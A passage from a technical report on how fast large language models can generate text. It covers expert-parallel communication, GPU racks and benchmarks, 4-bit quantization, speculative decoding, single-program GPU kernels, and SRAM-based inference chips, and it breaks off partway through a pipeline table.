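3. Each receiving GPU runs its expert on the token, along with all the other tokens that have arrived for that expert.
4. The GPUs return their results to GPU 5, using two bytes per number because accuracy suffers more at this point. This exchange is the combine step.
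5. GPU 5 adds up the results and starts on the next layer.

Unlike in an all-reduce, each GPU sends different data to different recipients, and the pattern changes with each token. The amounts are also larger than the 16-kilobyte partial result in an all-reduce for one Llama 3 70B token. If the shared expert counts as a ninth destination, each token requires sending 63 kilobytes in dispatch and 126 kilobytes in combine per layer, or about 11.5 megabytes in total over DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers.

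The route matters because an H800 server has two kinds of link with different speeds. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs in the same server, carries 200 GB per second in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable. Each GPU's network link to other servers carries 50 GB per second, of which about 40 is achievable. DeepSeek designed the model around this difference by sorting the 256 experts into eight groups, putting each group on one server, and restricting every token to experts from at most four groups. A GPU can then send a token once to each of those servers, where NVLink passes it to the right GPUs, so the token crosses the slower network at most four times instead of eight.

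Forwarding takes up part of the GPU, though. During training, DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of each H800's processing units for communication. For its online service, it skipped forwarding and sent everything through the network adapters, which left the whole GPU free for the model.

### The limit on ordinary links and on a rack

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast such a system could go if only the links held it back. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. The two exchanges in a layer then take:

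(1 byte + 2 bytes) × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB per second ≈ 121 microseconds

With two micro-batches taking turns, a layer takes twice as long. The same calculation for the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, uses links of 900 GB per second:

| | Ordinary network | 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed per GPU, one direction | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Both exchanges, one micro-batch | 121 µs | 6.7 µs |
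| One layer, two micro-batches | 242 µs | 13.4 µs |
| All 61 layers | 14.76 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Highest speed per user | 67 tokens/s | about 1,200 tokens/s |

Zhao and colleagues call the rack figure purely theoretical. Both results assume that computation takes no longer than communication, which is unrealistic for long texts, where attention takes most of the time. They also assume that links run at full speed. DeepSeek's network links achieved 40 GB per second in practice, which lowers the first limit to 54 tokens per second.

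The formula omits fixed delays, which matter much more on the rack because sending the data takes so little time there. If each dispatch and each combine took an extra 5 microseconds, about as long as an all-reduce in *SiFAR*'s tests, the limit would fall from about 1,200 to 490 tokens per second on the rack, but only from 67 to 63 on ordinary links.

The limit of 67 tokens per second for a single user assumes 32 tokens per GPU. With eight tokens per GPU, the links would carry a quarter of the data and allow about 270 tokens per second, at a higher cost per token. Drafting extra tokens, which DeepSeek found made generation 1.8 times as fast, would raise all of these limits.

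DeepSeek's actual speed of 21 tokens per second is 48 milliseconds per token. With 88 users per GPU and 40 GB per second, the network exchanges alone would take about 25 milliseconds, or roughly half of that time. Attention over the text, which averaged 4,989 tokens, probably takes up much of the rest.

### What the racks achieve in 2026

In an NVL72 rack, switches connect all 72 GPUs through NVLink, so any GPU can send data to any other at the full 900 GB per second. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* notes that ordinary links are 18 times slower, too slow for the GPUs to finish exchanging data while they compute. Operators who want to spread experts across many GPUs therefore need the rack.

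A single copy of a model is rarely spread over all 72 GPUs in the rack. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis compared a setup on the GB200 rack, with two prefill groups of eight GPUs and a decode group of 12, to one on the newer GB300 rack, with three prefill groups of eight and a decode group of 16. The two setups differed more in time to first token than in tokens per second, so comparing only output speeds would have understated the difference between them. Other GB300 setups spread the experts over 32 GPUs.

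These results come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* explains that the benchmark tests real hardware with increasing numbers of simultaneous requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The tests cover different serving programs and ways of dividing the model. The best results form a curve showing the highest throughput per GPU at each speed per user.

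In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including their subagents and the pauses while tools run. The text can grow to a million tokens, and SemiAnalysis gives a median input of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* has AgentX readings for the GB300 rack, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T NVIDIA Blackwell* has them for the GB200 rack. A further comparison from SemiAnalysis covers the B300, the same generation of GPU as in the GB300 rack but in ordinary eight-GPU servers:

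| System | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput per GPU (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 servers | 90 | 21,708 | $0.03 |
| B300 servers | 155 | 6,876 | $0.09 |
| GB200 rack | 100 | 65,387 | $0.008 |
| GB200 rack | 150 | 18,646 | $0.028 |
| GB200 rack | 200 | 3,017 | $0.17 |
| GB300 rack | 103 | 82,770 | $0.008 |
| GB300 rack | 168 | 21,937 | $0.029 |
| GB300 rack | 234 | 6,029 | $0.11 |

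The throughput figures are so high because they count input as well as output, and more than 95% of the input comes from a cache. They can't be compared with the 14,800 output tokens per second of DeepSeek's servers in 2025.

Going from 103 to 234 tokens per second on the GB300 rack makes each user's output 2.3 times as fast but cuts throughput by a factor of 14. Under Steinhardt's square-root rule, the cost would have risen by a factor of about 1.5. The fall in throughput is steeper on the GB200 rack, where doubling the speed cuts it by a factor of 22.

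The comparison between B300 servers and the GB300 rack is the closest thing to a test of the links. Each GPU in the rack processes 4.1 times as many tokens as each GPU in the servers at 90 tokens per second per user, and 2.9 times as many at 155. But other things also improve from one system to the next. The GB200 and GB300 racks have equally fast links, yet the GB300 had up to 2.83 times the throughput in SemiAnalysis' test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. One reason may be that the GB300 has 1.5 times as much memory, which leaves room for larger batches, according to LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026).

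Comparisons across generations give much larger numbers. SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 rack delivered up to 55 times the performance of H100s at 75 tokens per second per user. LMSYS reports that in the benchmark's first release, the gain from the H100's generation to the GB200's was at most fourfold for DeepSeek R1. A system close to its top speed serves very few users, so almost any faster system looks many times better at that speed.

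The rack has no such advantage for a single user, because one token uses too few experts to occupy 72 GPUs. In SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5 with 8,000 tokens of input, an eight-GPU server with software specialized for one user reached 340 tokens per second, while the best result on a GB300 rack with conventional software was 181.

### From 596 to 848 tokens per second for one user

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a smaller model with 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active during decode. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported on November 8 that the model ran at 848 tokens per second for one agent on a GB300 NVL72. That was 42% faster than a reading of 596 on the same rack about a month earlier. EconoTimes does not name the tester.

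The readings may come from Artificial Analysis, which tests this model on GB300 racks with simulated coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* features three GB300 setups for the model. Each uses only two or four of the rack's 72 GPUs, and all draft five tokens at a time with speculative decoding. If the 848 comes from a setup like these, it shows little about what the rack's links can do, and a single server with the same GPUs might match it.

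Software is the most likely explanation for most of the 42% gain, but the two readings don't isolate its effect. EconoTimes points out that even with an unchanged rack, the gain could have come from the model, the serving software or the hardware. DeepSeek released an updated version of V4.1 Flash in October, between the two readings, so the model itself may have changed.

Other tests show that software alone can produce gains of this size or more. PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, reports that throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 GPUs rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU between April and June 2026, with speed held at about 50 tokens per second for each user. The gains came from larger decode batches, better code for 4-bit experts and separate settings for each level of load. NVIDIA also says its software cut the cost of DeepSeek V4 tokens to as little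 as a fifth in one month.

Those gains are in throughput, but speed per user has risen too. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's AI system rewrote the serving software for V4.1 Flash on B200 GPUs. With more than 100 simultaneous sessions, the new software served each user twice as fast as vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. It also beat every comparable published setup on the newer GB300. doubleAI sells this service and ran the comparison itself.

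EconoTimes mentions a still higher InferenceX result for V4.1 Flash, 1,205 tokens per second with a compiler from Together AI. Customers were getting 230 tokens per second from the October version of the model, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, about a quarter of the best rack reading.

### What InferenceX and MLPerf measure

InferenceX is useful because it reports a whole curve and repeats its tests as software improves. But each point on the curve comes from a configuration chosen for one steady load. Real traffic rises and falls, as DeepSeek's did between day and night, and an operator can't rearrange a rack every time the number of users changes. The results also depend on how much work has gone into tuning each system, and Nvidia gives SemiAnalysis access to its newest hardware.

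The AgentX sessions are public, so anyone can repeat the test, but vendors can also tune their systems to it. Artificial Analysis gives vendors 500 sample sessions to tune with for its own agent benchmark and keeps the full test set private, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The benchmark's sessions are shorter than AgentX's, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens.

MLPerf Inference, which reached version 6.1 in September 2026, is an older benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run a prescribed model on a prescribed dataset and submit their results. For DeepSeek R1, the dataset has 4,388 problems. The 16-bit model answers 81.9% of them correctly, and a submitted system has to reach 99% of that accuracy, so vendors can lower precision to gain speed only if they still meet this requirement.

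StorageReview reports that Nvidia linked four GB300 racks through an InfiniBand network for version 6.0 of MLPerf, in the largest submission up to then. Nvidia's table of MLPerf results lists 2.71 million tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 on 288 GB300 GPUs, and 1.18 million on the 72 GPUs of the next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Each Vera Rubin GPU therefore produced about 16,400 tokens per second, about 1.75 times the 9,400 from each GB300 GPU.

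The table does not give each user's speed, so it can't show the tradeoff that InferenceX measures. R1 also dates from January 2025, and a test made of separate problems is a poor model of an agent that keeps adding to a long history. MLCommons now has another test, MLPerf Endpoints, in which agents carry their histories from turn to turn. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Vera Rubin had the best agent results in the first version of that test.

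Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 depends heavily on the measure. On AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA claims up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. At about that speed, the GB300 has lost three quarters of the throughput it has at 103 tokens per second per user. A newer rack that can still serve large batches at that speed will have many times the GB300's throughput there, even if it processes bulk work less than twice as fast. The 30-fold figure is more relevant to forecasts of speed in 2030 than the bulk-work figure, but it measures how many users can get 160 tokens per second, not how fast the rack could run for one of them.

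## A trillion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs

The 848 tokens per second on a GB300 rack came from a model with 16 billion active parameters. In June 2026, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported that a larger model, with about a trillion parameters, generated more than 1,000 tokens per second, peaking near 1,200, on a single server with eight standard data-center GPUs (*MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026). Xiaomi built the system with TileRT, a team that writes software for fast inference.

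UltraSpeed was about ten times as fast as the standard version, which implies a standard speed of roughly 100 tokens per second. It cost three times as much per token, close to the 3.2 times that Steinhardt's square-root rule gives for a tenfold speedup, though Xiaomi called the price promotional. The service ran as a trial from June 9 to 23 for customers who had applied. In September, Xiaomi's product page *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* still listed the commercial release as coming soon.

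The speed comes from storing most of the weights in 4 bits, drafting several tokens at once, and running the whole model as one continuous program on the GPUs.

### Four-bit experts

MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a mixture of experts. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a guide to running the model, lists 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Of the 70 layers, 69 have 384 experts each, and each token uses eight of them. The size of an expert follows from these numbers, because the inactive parameters are the 376 experts per layer that a token skips:

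978 billion ÷ (69 × 376) ≈ 38 million parameters per expert

The experts therefore hold about 98% of the model's parameters. But each token uses only about 21 billion expert parameters, plus another 21 billion in the rest of the model, such as the attention steps.

The standard version stores its weights in 8 bits. Xiaomi reduced the experts to 4 bits and left everything else at its original precision, because quantizing the whole model made it worse at complex reasoning and code. A 4-bit number has only 16 codes. In MXFP4, the format Xiaomi chose, these codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, and each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. A weight that equals 2.4 after scaling is rounded to 2.

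To limit the damage from rounding, Xiaomi used quantization-aware training, in which the model runs with rounded weights so that training adjusts them to work well in that form. Xiaomi found the 4-bit model's overall capability essentially equal to the 8-bit version's on a set of benchmarks. It has published the 4-bit weights, so others can repeat the comparison.

Quantization cuts the model from about 1,020 GB to 520 GB, not counting the scaling factors. Memory reads for a single token fall much less, from 42 GB to about 32 GB, because half of the active parameters are outside the experts. The saving grows when the model processes several tokens together, as in speculative decoding.

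### Why speculative decoding leaves the output unchanged

Quantization changes the model slightly, but speculative decoding can produce several tokens per forward pass without changing the model's output at all. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a method that works with any draft model:

1. The draft model proposes several tokens in a row. For each one, the software records q, the probability the draft model gave it.
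2. The large model processes all the proposals in one forward pass, much as it processes a prompt. This yields its own probability, p, for every possible token at each position.
3. The software goes through the proposals in order. It accepts a token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p ÷ q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement. The chance of each possible replacement is proportional to p − q, or zero where q is larger.
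5. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

Each pass of the large model therefore yields at least one token, even if the draft is useless.

Suppose the next word can only be "red", "blue" or "green":

| Word | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
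|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 60% | 40% | 2/3 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| blue | 30% | 40% | 1 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| green | 10% | 20% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The draft model proposes "red" too often, so the software rejects a third of those proposals, or 20% of all proposals. It then replaces each rejected "red" with "blue" or "green" with equal probability, because the large model gives each of them 10 percentage points more than the draft model does. The final probabilities match the large model's exactly.

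The same argument works for any vocabulary. The draft model proposes a token with probability q, and the software accepts it with probability p ÷ q, or 1 if p is larger than q. This produces the token with probability min(p, q). Replacements add the missing p − min(p, q), so the total is always p.

*Meet the Future Halfway* (2026) notes that this result holds in exact arithmetic. On a real chip, rounding can differ slightly between a pass over eight tokens and a pass over one. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the software simply keeps the proposals before the first one that differs from the large model's choice, then uses that choice instead.

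A poor draft model costs speed but not quality. If the software accepts each proposal with average probability α and the draft has γ tokens, the expected yield is:

tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

This assumes that the chance of acceptance is the same at every position. With α = 0.8 and five proposals, a pass yields 3.7 tokens. The large model also does 1.63 times as much arithmetic per finished token, because it processes proposals that the software rejects. For a single user this adds almost no time, since the arithmetic units are otherwise mostly idle. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast. Even a lookup table that predicted each word from the one before it made translation 1.25 times as fast.

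### Drafting a whole block at once

An ordinary draft model writes its proposals one after another, so seven proposals take seven passes of the draft model. Developers keep such models very small to save time, which makes their guesses worse. The time per token is:

(time to draft + time to check) ÷ tokens per pass

*DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) shortens the drafting time by filling in a whole block of missing tokens in one pass. A longer block takes hardly any more time, so the draft model can have five layers, compared with one in EAGLE-3, a leading earlier method.

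The large model's layers compute information that helps predict several tokens ahead, and DFlash also feeds this information into every layer of the draft model. Without this information, the speedup was only two to three times.

DFlash made Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, run 6.1 times as fast on a set of mathematics problems as it did with ordinary decoding, with 7.9 tokens per pass. EAGLE-3 made it 2.1 times as fast. In these tests, the model always picked its most likely token. With random sampling, which most chat services use, DFlash's speedup fell to 4.8 times on the same problems and was 3.6 times on harder competition problems.

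Xiaomi trained its own DFlash model for MiMo. This draft model writes blocks of eight tokens, compared with 16 for Chen and colleagues, so the large model has fewer tokens to check in each block. The draft model uses only recent text, so the computation per block stays constant as the conversation grows.

Xiaomi reports an average of 6.3 tokens per pass in coding. At that rate, 1,000 tokens per second requires far fewer passes than tokens:

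1,000 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 159 passes per second, or 6.3 milliseconds per pass

If the time per pass stays the same, the speed depends directly on how many tokens the software accepts:

| Task | Tokens per pass | Speed at 159 passes per second (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, best samples | 7.14 | 1,130 |
| Coding, average | 6.30 | 1,000 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 5.56 | 880 |
| Agents | 4.29 | 680 |
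| Open conversation, if acceptance falls to 3 | 3.00 | 480 |

The best coding samples could explain most of the peak near 1,200 tokens per second. Xiaomi gives no number for open conversation but says that acceptance is not yet high, because many continuations are plausible. By Leviathan and colleagues' formula, with seven proposed tokens per pass, a drop in the acceptance rate from 93% to 68% cuts output from 6.3 tokens per pass to 3, which roughly halves the speed.

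The figure of 1,000 tokens per second is therefore best read as the speed for coding. Agents, which benefit most from fast generation, would run at about two thirds of that speed.

### One continuous program on the GPU

A GPU normally runs thousands of small programs, called kernels, for each token. Each kernel does one job, such as a matrix multiplication, and writes its result to memory for the next kernel to read. TileRT's *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model* attributes most of the lost time at high speeds to the gaps between kernels. A pass through MiMo's 70 layers takes 6.3 milliseconds, or 90 microseconds per layer, so even gaps of a few microseconds matter.

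Engineers can record a sequence of kernels and start it with one command, which removes much of the starting delay. But the kernels still run separately, and each one clears the fast on-chip memory when it ends. TileRT instead compiles the entire model into one program that stays on the GPU until the answer is complete. Some groups of threads fetch the next weights while others do the multiplications or exchange data between GPUs, and intermediate results can stay on the chip.

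*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) tested TileRT on GLM-5, which has about as many active parameters as MiMo. TileRT reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s with 8-bit weights. The best conventional software reached 136 with the same weights and 256 with 4-bit weights. The prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens long.

The test supports Xiaomi's explanation of the speedup but does not confirm MiMo's reported speed, which also depends on 4-bit experts and DFlash. TileRT's description is similar: the continuous program raised speeds from dozens of tokens per second to hundreds, and passing 1,000 required designing the model and the software together.

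*SiFAR* reports that, on eight H200s, its single-program baseline was 1.3 times as fast as the serving program vLLM on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 times as fast on Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters.

The drawback is the work each new model requires. A change to the attention method or the routing can invalidate much of the compiled schedule. In August, TileRT's public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Shan and colleagues noted that GLM-5.1 was already a generation old.

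### How many users one server can carry

As of version 0.1.5, TileRT handled one request at a time on each decode server. If UltraSpeed worked the same way, a server would produce 3.6 million tokens per hour for a single user. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price in the earlier examples, decoding would cost $4.40 per million tokens, or $9.30 if acceptance fell to three tokens per pass. Idle time between requests would raise the cost. By comparison, each of DeepSeek's eight-GPU decode servers in early 2025 produced 14,800 tokens per second for about 700 users.

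The eight GPUs are also only part of the system. Shan and colleagues describe deployments in which other servers handle prefill with vLLM and send the KV cache to the TileRT server.

Xiaomi (2026) says that more than 3,000 companies and developers applied for the trial within 12 hours. If each eight-GPU server handled one request at a time, serving 3,000 applicants at once would take 24,000 GPUs. Xiaomi limited chat sessions to 30 minutes and ended them after five idle minutes, which suggests that each session tied up scarce capacity.

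More users per server should be possible, since Xiaomi says it chose small blocks partly to increase concurrency. The experts set the price of adding them. The eight tokens in a draft mostly use different experts, just as different users' tokens do. If they choose experts at random, the amounts are:

| Users | Tokens per pass | Experts read per layer | Data read, 8-bit experts | Data read, 4-bit experts | Reading time on eight B200s, 4-bit experts |
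|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without drafting | 1 | 8 | 42 GB | 32 GB | 0.5 ms |
| 1 | 8 | 60 | 176 GB | 99 GB | 1.5 ms |
| 4 | 32 | 188 | 511 GB | 266 GB | 4.2 ms |
| 16 | 128 | 358 | 953 GB | 487 GB | 7.6 ms |

The times are lower limits for reading the weights alone. Xiaomi does not name its GPU, but the B200 is a plausible choice. Neighbouring tokens may share experts more often than they would by chance, which would reduce the number of weights to be read.

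For one user, 4-bit experts cut the reading by 44% with drafting and by a quarter without it. With drafting, reading takes only 1.5 of the 6.3 milliseconds, and the rest goes to drafting, attention, communication and other delays. If the other time stayed constant as users were added, four users would each get about 700 tokens per second in coding, and 16 users would each get about 500. With 16 users, the server would produce about eight times as many tokens in total as it does for one.

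The remainder would not stay constant with many users, because checking drafts eventually requires too much arithmetic. *DScale* (2026) measured DFlash with Qwen3-8B on one A100 and 16 simultaneous requests. Each pass checked 256 tokens, 16 per request, and about 156 are enough to keep an A100's arithmetic units fully busy. Checking took 83% of the GPU's working time and drafting took 11%. Once the arithmetic units are fully busy, every rejected token takes time away from other users, so an operator with many users per server should draft fewer tokens.

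Shan and colleagues measured how much throughput TileRT gives up for speed. With 12 simultaneous requests and 8,000-token prompts, conventional software on GB300 GPUs processed 240 tokens per second per GPU, counting input and output, and gave each user 154 tokens per second. TileRT processed 160 per GPU, a third less, but gave its one user 340, more than twice the speed. The loss is much greater against a conventional server tuned for low cost, which can process thousands of tokens per second on each GPU.

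### Multi-token prediction and diffusion models

MiMo already came with another way to draft tokens, called multi-token prediction. Developers train a few extra layers along with the model to predict tokens beyond the next one. The model then checks these predictions as it would any other draft, so the output stays the same. According to vLLM, MiMo's three extra layers help it generate text about three times as fast, compared with 1.8 times for DeepSeek-V3. DFlash can speed up generation more because it drafts more tokens at once, but it requires a separate draft model, trained after the large one.

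Diffusion language models use block drafting to write the final text, with no larger model checking the result. They start with a block of masked tokens and fill in many of them in each pass, usually over several passes. Mercury 2 reached 939 tokens per second this way, close to Xiaomi's figure for MiMo.

Speculative decoding preserves the output of a strong existing model, whereas the quality of a diffusion model's answers depends on the diffusion model itself. Chen and colleagues write that open diffusion models usually perform worse than ordinary ones and often need so many passes to produce good text that they lose much of their speed advantage. LLaDA, an early example, roughly matched Llama 3.1 8B, which is far less capable than a trillion-parameter flagship. DFlash avoids this problem by using diffusion only for the draft.

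| Method | Example | Measured result | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draft model | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | 2 to 3 times as fast | none |
| Multi-token prediction | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | about 3 times as fast | none |
| DFlash | Qwen3-8B | 3.6 to 6.1 times as fast on mathematics | none |
| Diffusion language model | Mercury 2 | 939 tokens/s | depends on the model; open ones usually trail |

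### Shorter waits between GPUs

Drafting spreads the fixed delays of a pass over several tokens. Shortening those delays would speed up every pass, including passes where the software rejects most of the draft.

*SiFAR*, from July 2026, more than halved the time for an all-reduce among eight GPUs by making three changes to the standard method. First, each GPU alternates between two storage areas, so it never overwrites data that another GPU may still be reading. Second, the switch that connects the GPUs adds up the partial results and sends each GPU one total instead of seven inputs. Third, each GPU starts reading without waiting for confirmation that the others are ready, then checks a flag and repeats the exchange if they were not.

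For Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, about a third of these early reads failed, but repeating them reduced speed by less than two percentage points. The check could in theory miss an error if a GPU that was ahead fell behind at the wrong moment, but in 100,000 decoding steps the results always matched those of the standard method.

For a single user, the faster all-reduce made Llama 3.1 8B 18.6% faster and Qwen3.5-397B 13.1% faster than software that already ran each model as one program. With four users, the gain for Llama fell to 10.2%, because other work then takes up more of each pass. Checking a block of drafted tokens also increases the share of other work, so *SiFAR* would probably add less than 18.6% to the speed of a system like UltraSpeed. The faster all-reduce works on existing models without retraining.

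Kog, a startup that writes inference software, reached much higher speeds in May 2026 with a much smaller model. Its Laneformer 2B generates 3,000 tokens per second for one request on eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs and 2,100 on eight H200s, with 16-bit weights and no speculative decoding. The eight H200s could read the model's 2.3 billion weights in 0.12 milliseconds, but they take four times as long, 0.48 milliseconds, to generate each token.

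Laneformer also has only 15 layers. At 3,000 tokens per second, each layer takes 22 microseconds. Even if its layers were no larger than Laneformer's, a model with MiMo's 70 layers would take 1.6 milliseconds per pass at that speed, or about 640 passes per second. Laneformer is also a weak model. It solves 45% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and answers 31% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly, where guessing would give about 25%.

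Kog designed Laneformer to hide communication instead of shortening it. Kog's *Delayed Tensor Parallelism for Faster Transformer Inference* describes a model in which the GPUs do not wait for each all-reduce to finish. They exchange partial results while running the next blocks, then use those results after a delay, which is two blocks in Laneformer. Kog found that removing the communication entirely made a newly trained model much worse, while delaying it kept quality close to a standard transformer's.

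A developer has to train a model this way from the start. In the online discussion *Real-time LLM Inference on Standard GPUs* (NicoConstant, 2026), a Kog representative confirmed this but said the method matters mainly above 10,000 tokens per second. Between 1,000 and 5,000, Kog expects ordinary tensor parallelism to be enough, because its software completes an all-reduce in under 3 microseconds and keeps loading weights during it.

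Other researchers have changed the model's design for the same purpose. *Ladder-Residual* also rearranges the layers so that communication and computation overlap, and made a 70-billion-parameter model 29% faster on eight devices. Its quality tests used newly trained models of only 1 and 3 billion parameters, though part of an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model can also be converted. Apple's *SPD* skips some exchanges in Llama 2 70B, cutting response time on eight GPUs by about 20% and accuracy by less than 1%. *Parallel Track Transformers* (2026), also from Apple, proposes a new architecture with up to 16 times fewer exchanges.

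| Method | Model size | Reported result on eight GPUs | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SiFAR* | 8 billion; 397 billion | 18.6%; 13.1% faster | no |
| *SPD* | 70 billion | about 20% less waiting | adapts an existing model |
| *Ladder-Residual* | 70 billion | 29% faster | yes, or partial conversion |
| Kog, delayed tensor parallelism | 2.3 billion | 2,100 to 3,000 tokens/s in total; no separate gain | yes |

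Commenters in the discussion doubted that Kog's speeds would carry over to large models. One reported about 500 tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter model on a single workstation GPU with default settings. Kog predicts 1,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on the next generation of GPUs. Kog's representative expected speculative decoding to multiply Kog's speeds by two to six, but to be more difficult with mixture-of-experts models. Kog's engineers rewrite each model by hand for each type of chip, which can take months.

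## Chips built for fast inference: Groq, Cerebras and Taalas

The GPUs in the earlier examples keep a model's weights in HBM and read them again for every forward pass. Groq, Cerebras and Taalas design chips that hold the weights on the processor itself, which makes reading them much faster. In February 2026, Cerebras hardware ran an OpenAI coding model at over 1,200 tokens per second, and a Taalas chip ran an 8-billion-parameter model at about 17,000. But each chip can hold only a small part of a large model. A model with a trillion parameters needs dozens of Cerebras' chips or thousands of Groq's, usually connected in a pipeline.

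### Fast memory and its size

Groq and Cerebras store weights in SRAM, which sits right beside the arithmetic units, so they can read it very quickly. But SRAM takes up much more silicon than the memory in HBM, because it needs about six transistors per bit instead of one.

The last two columns of this table give the number of chips needed to hold a model's weights at 8 bits, with no room for KV caches:

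| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (HBM) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 1 | 13 |
| Nvidia Rubin (HBM) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms | 1 | 4 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 2.9 µs | 305 | about 4,350 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3.3 µs | 140 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2.1 µs | 2 | 23 |
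| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 1.0 µs | 2 | 23 |

The figures for Groq 3 come from Nvidia, which now sells the chip, and those for the two Cerebras chips come from ServeTheHome. Nvidia puts 256 Groq 3 chips in a rack, for a total of 128 GB of memory. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* notes that a single mainstream GPU accelerator has more.

### Groq: many small chips on a fixed schedule

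A GPU schedules its operations while it is running, so the time a step takes varies slightly. GPUs that work together therefore need synchronization barriers, which took up more than half the time of an eight-GPU all-reduce in *SiFAR*'s tests.

Groq's compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions, sets the time of every calculation, memory access and transfer in advance, so data arrives at each chip at a known time. According to NVIDIA, the hardware corrects for small differences between the chips' clocks, so that hundreds of chips work as one machine with only occasional synchronization by software. Each chip also passes on data for others, and ServeTheHome notes that the network has no hardware flow control because the compiler has already scheduled the traffic.

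### Cerebras: a chip the size of a wafer

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips. Cerebras leaves almost the whole wafer as one chip, which Willison puts at 57 times the size of an H100. The Cerebras chip has 900,000 small cores, each with its own piece of the SRAM, so data can move between cores without leaving the silicon.

The wafer's total bandwidth overstates the speed for one user. Each core reads only its own memory, and a layer's weights occupy only some of the cores. Since a token goes through one layer at a time, it can't use most of the wafer's bandwidth at any moment. This helps explain why Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but at most 30 times the speed per user, as described in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026).

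The Turbo version, from August 2026, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. It also uses nearly twice the power, so Xie and colleagues expect little improvement in performance per watt. Its memory is still 44 GB.

### Taalas: one model built into the chip

Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the chip's circuits during manufacturing. Its HC1 chip has no HBM and does not load a model. It runs Llama 3.1 8B at 16,960 tokens per second on about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). At that speed, each token takes 59 microseconds, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers.

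To save space, Taalas stores the weights in a mix of 3 and 6 bits, which the company calls "aggressive", according to Willison. Its next generation of chips will use 4 bits. The chip can accept a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the model's behaviour, but any larger change requires a new chip. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas presented the HC1.

If one chip holds 8 billion parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips, each with different weights. An operator would have to be confident that customers would still want the model years later. AMD evidently sees a market. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that AMD agreed on August 6, 2026 to buy Taalas.

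### How a token moves through a pipeline

Each chip or group of chips in a pipeline forms one stage. Suppose four wafers each hold a quarter of the layers and take 0.1 milliseconds to run them. User A's token passes through all four and comes out after 0.4 milliseconds. Only then does wafer 1 have the input for A's next token. If A were the only user, each wafer would be idle three quarters of the time, so the operator fills the gaps with other users' tokens:

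| Time | Wafer 1 | Wafer 2 | Wafer 3 | Wafer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 ms | A, token 1 | idle | idle | idle |
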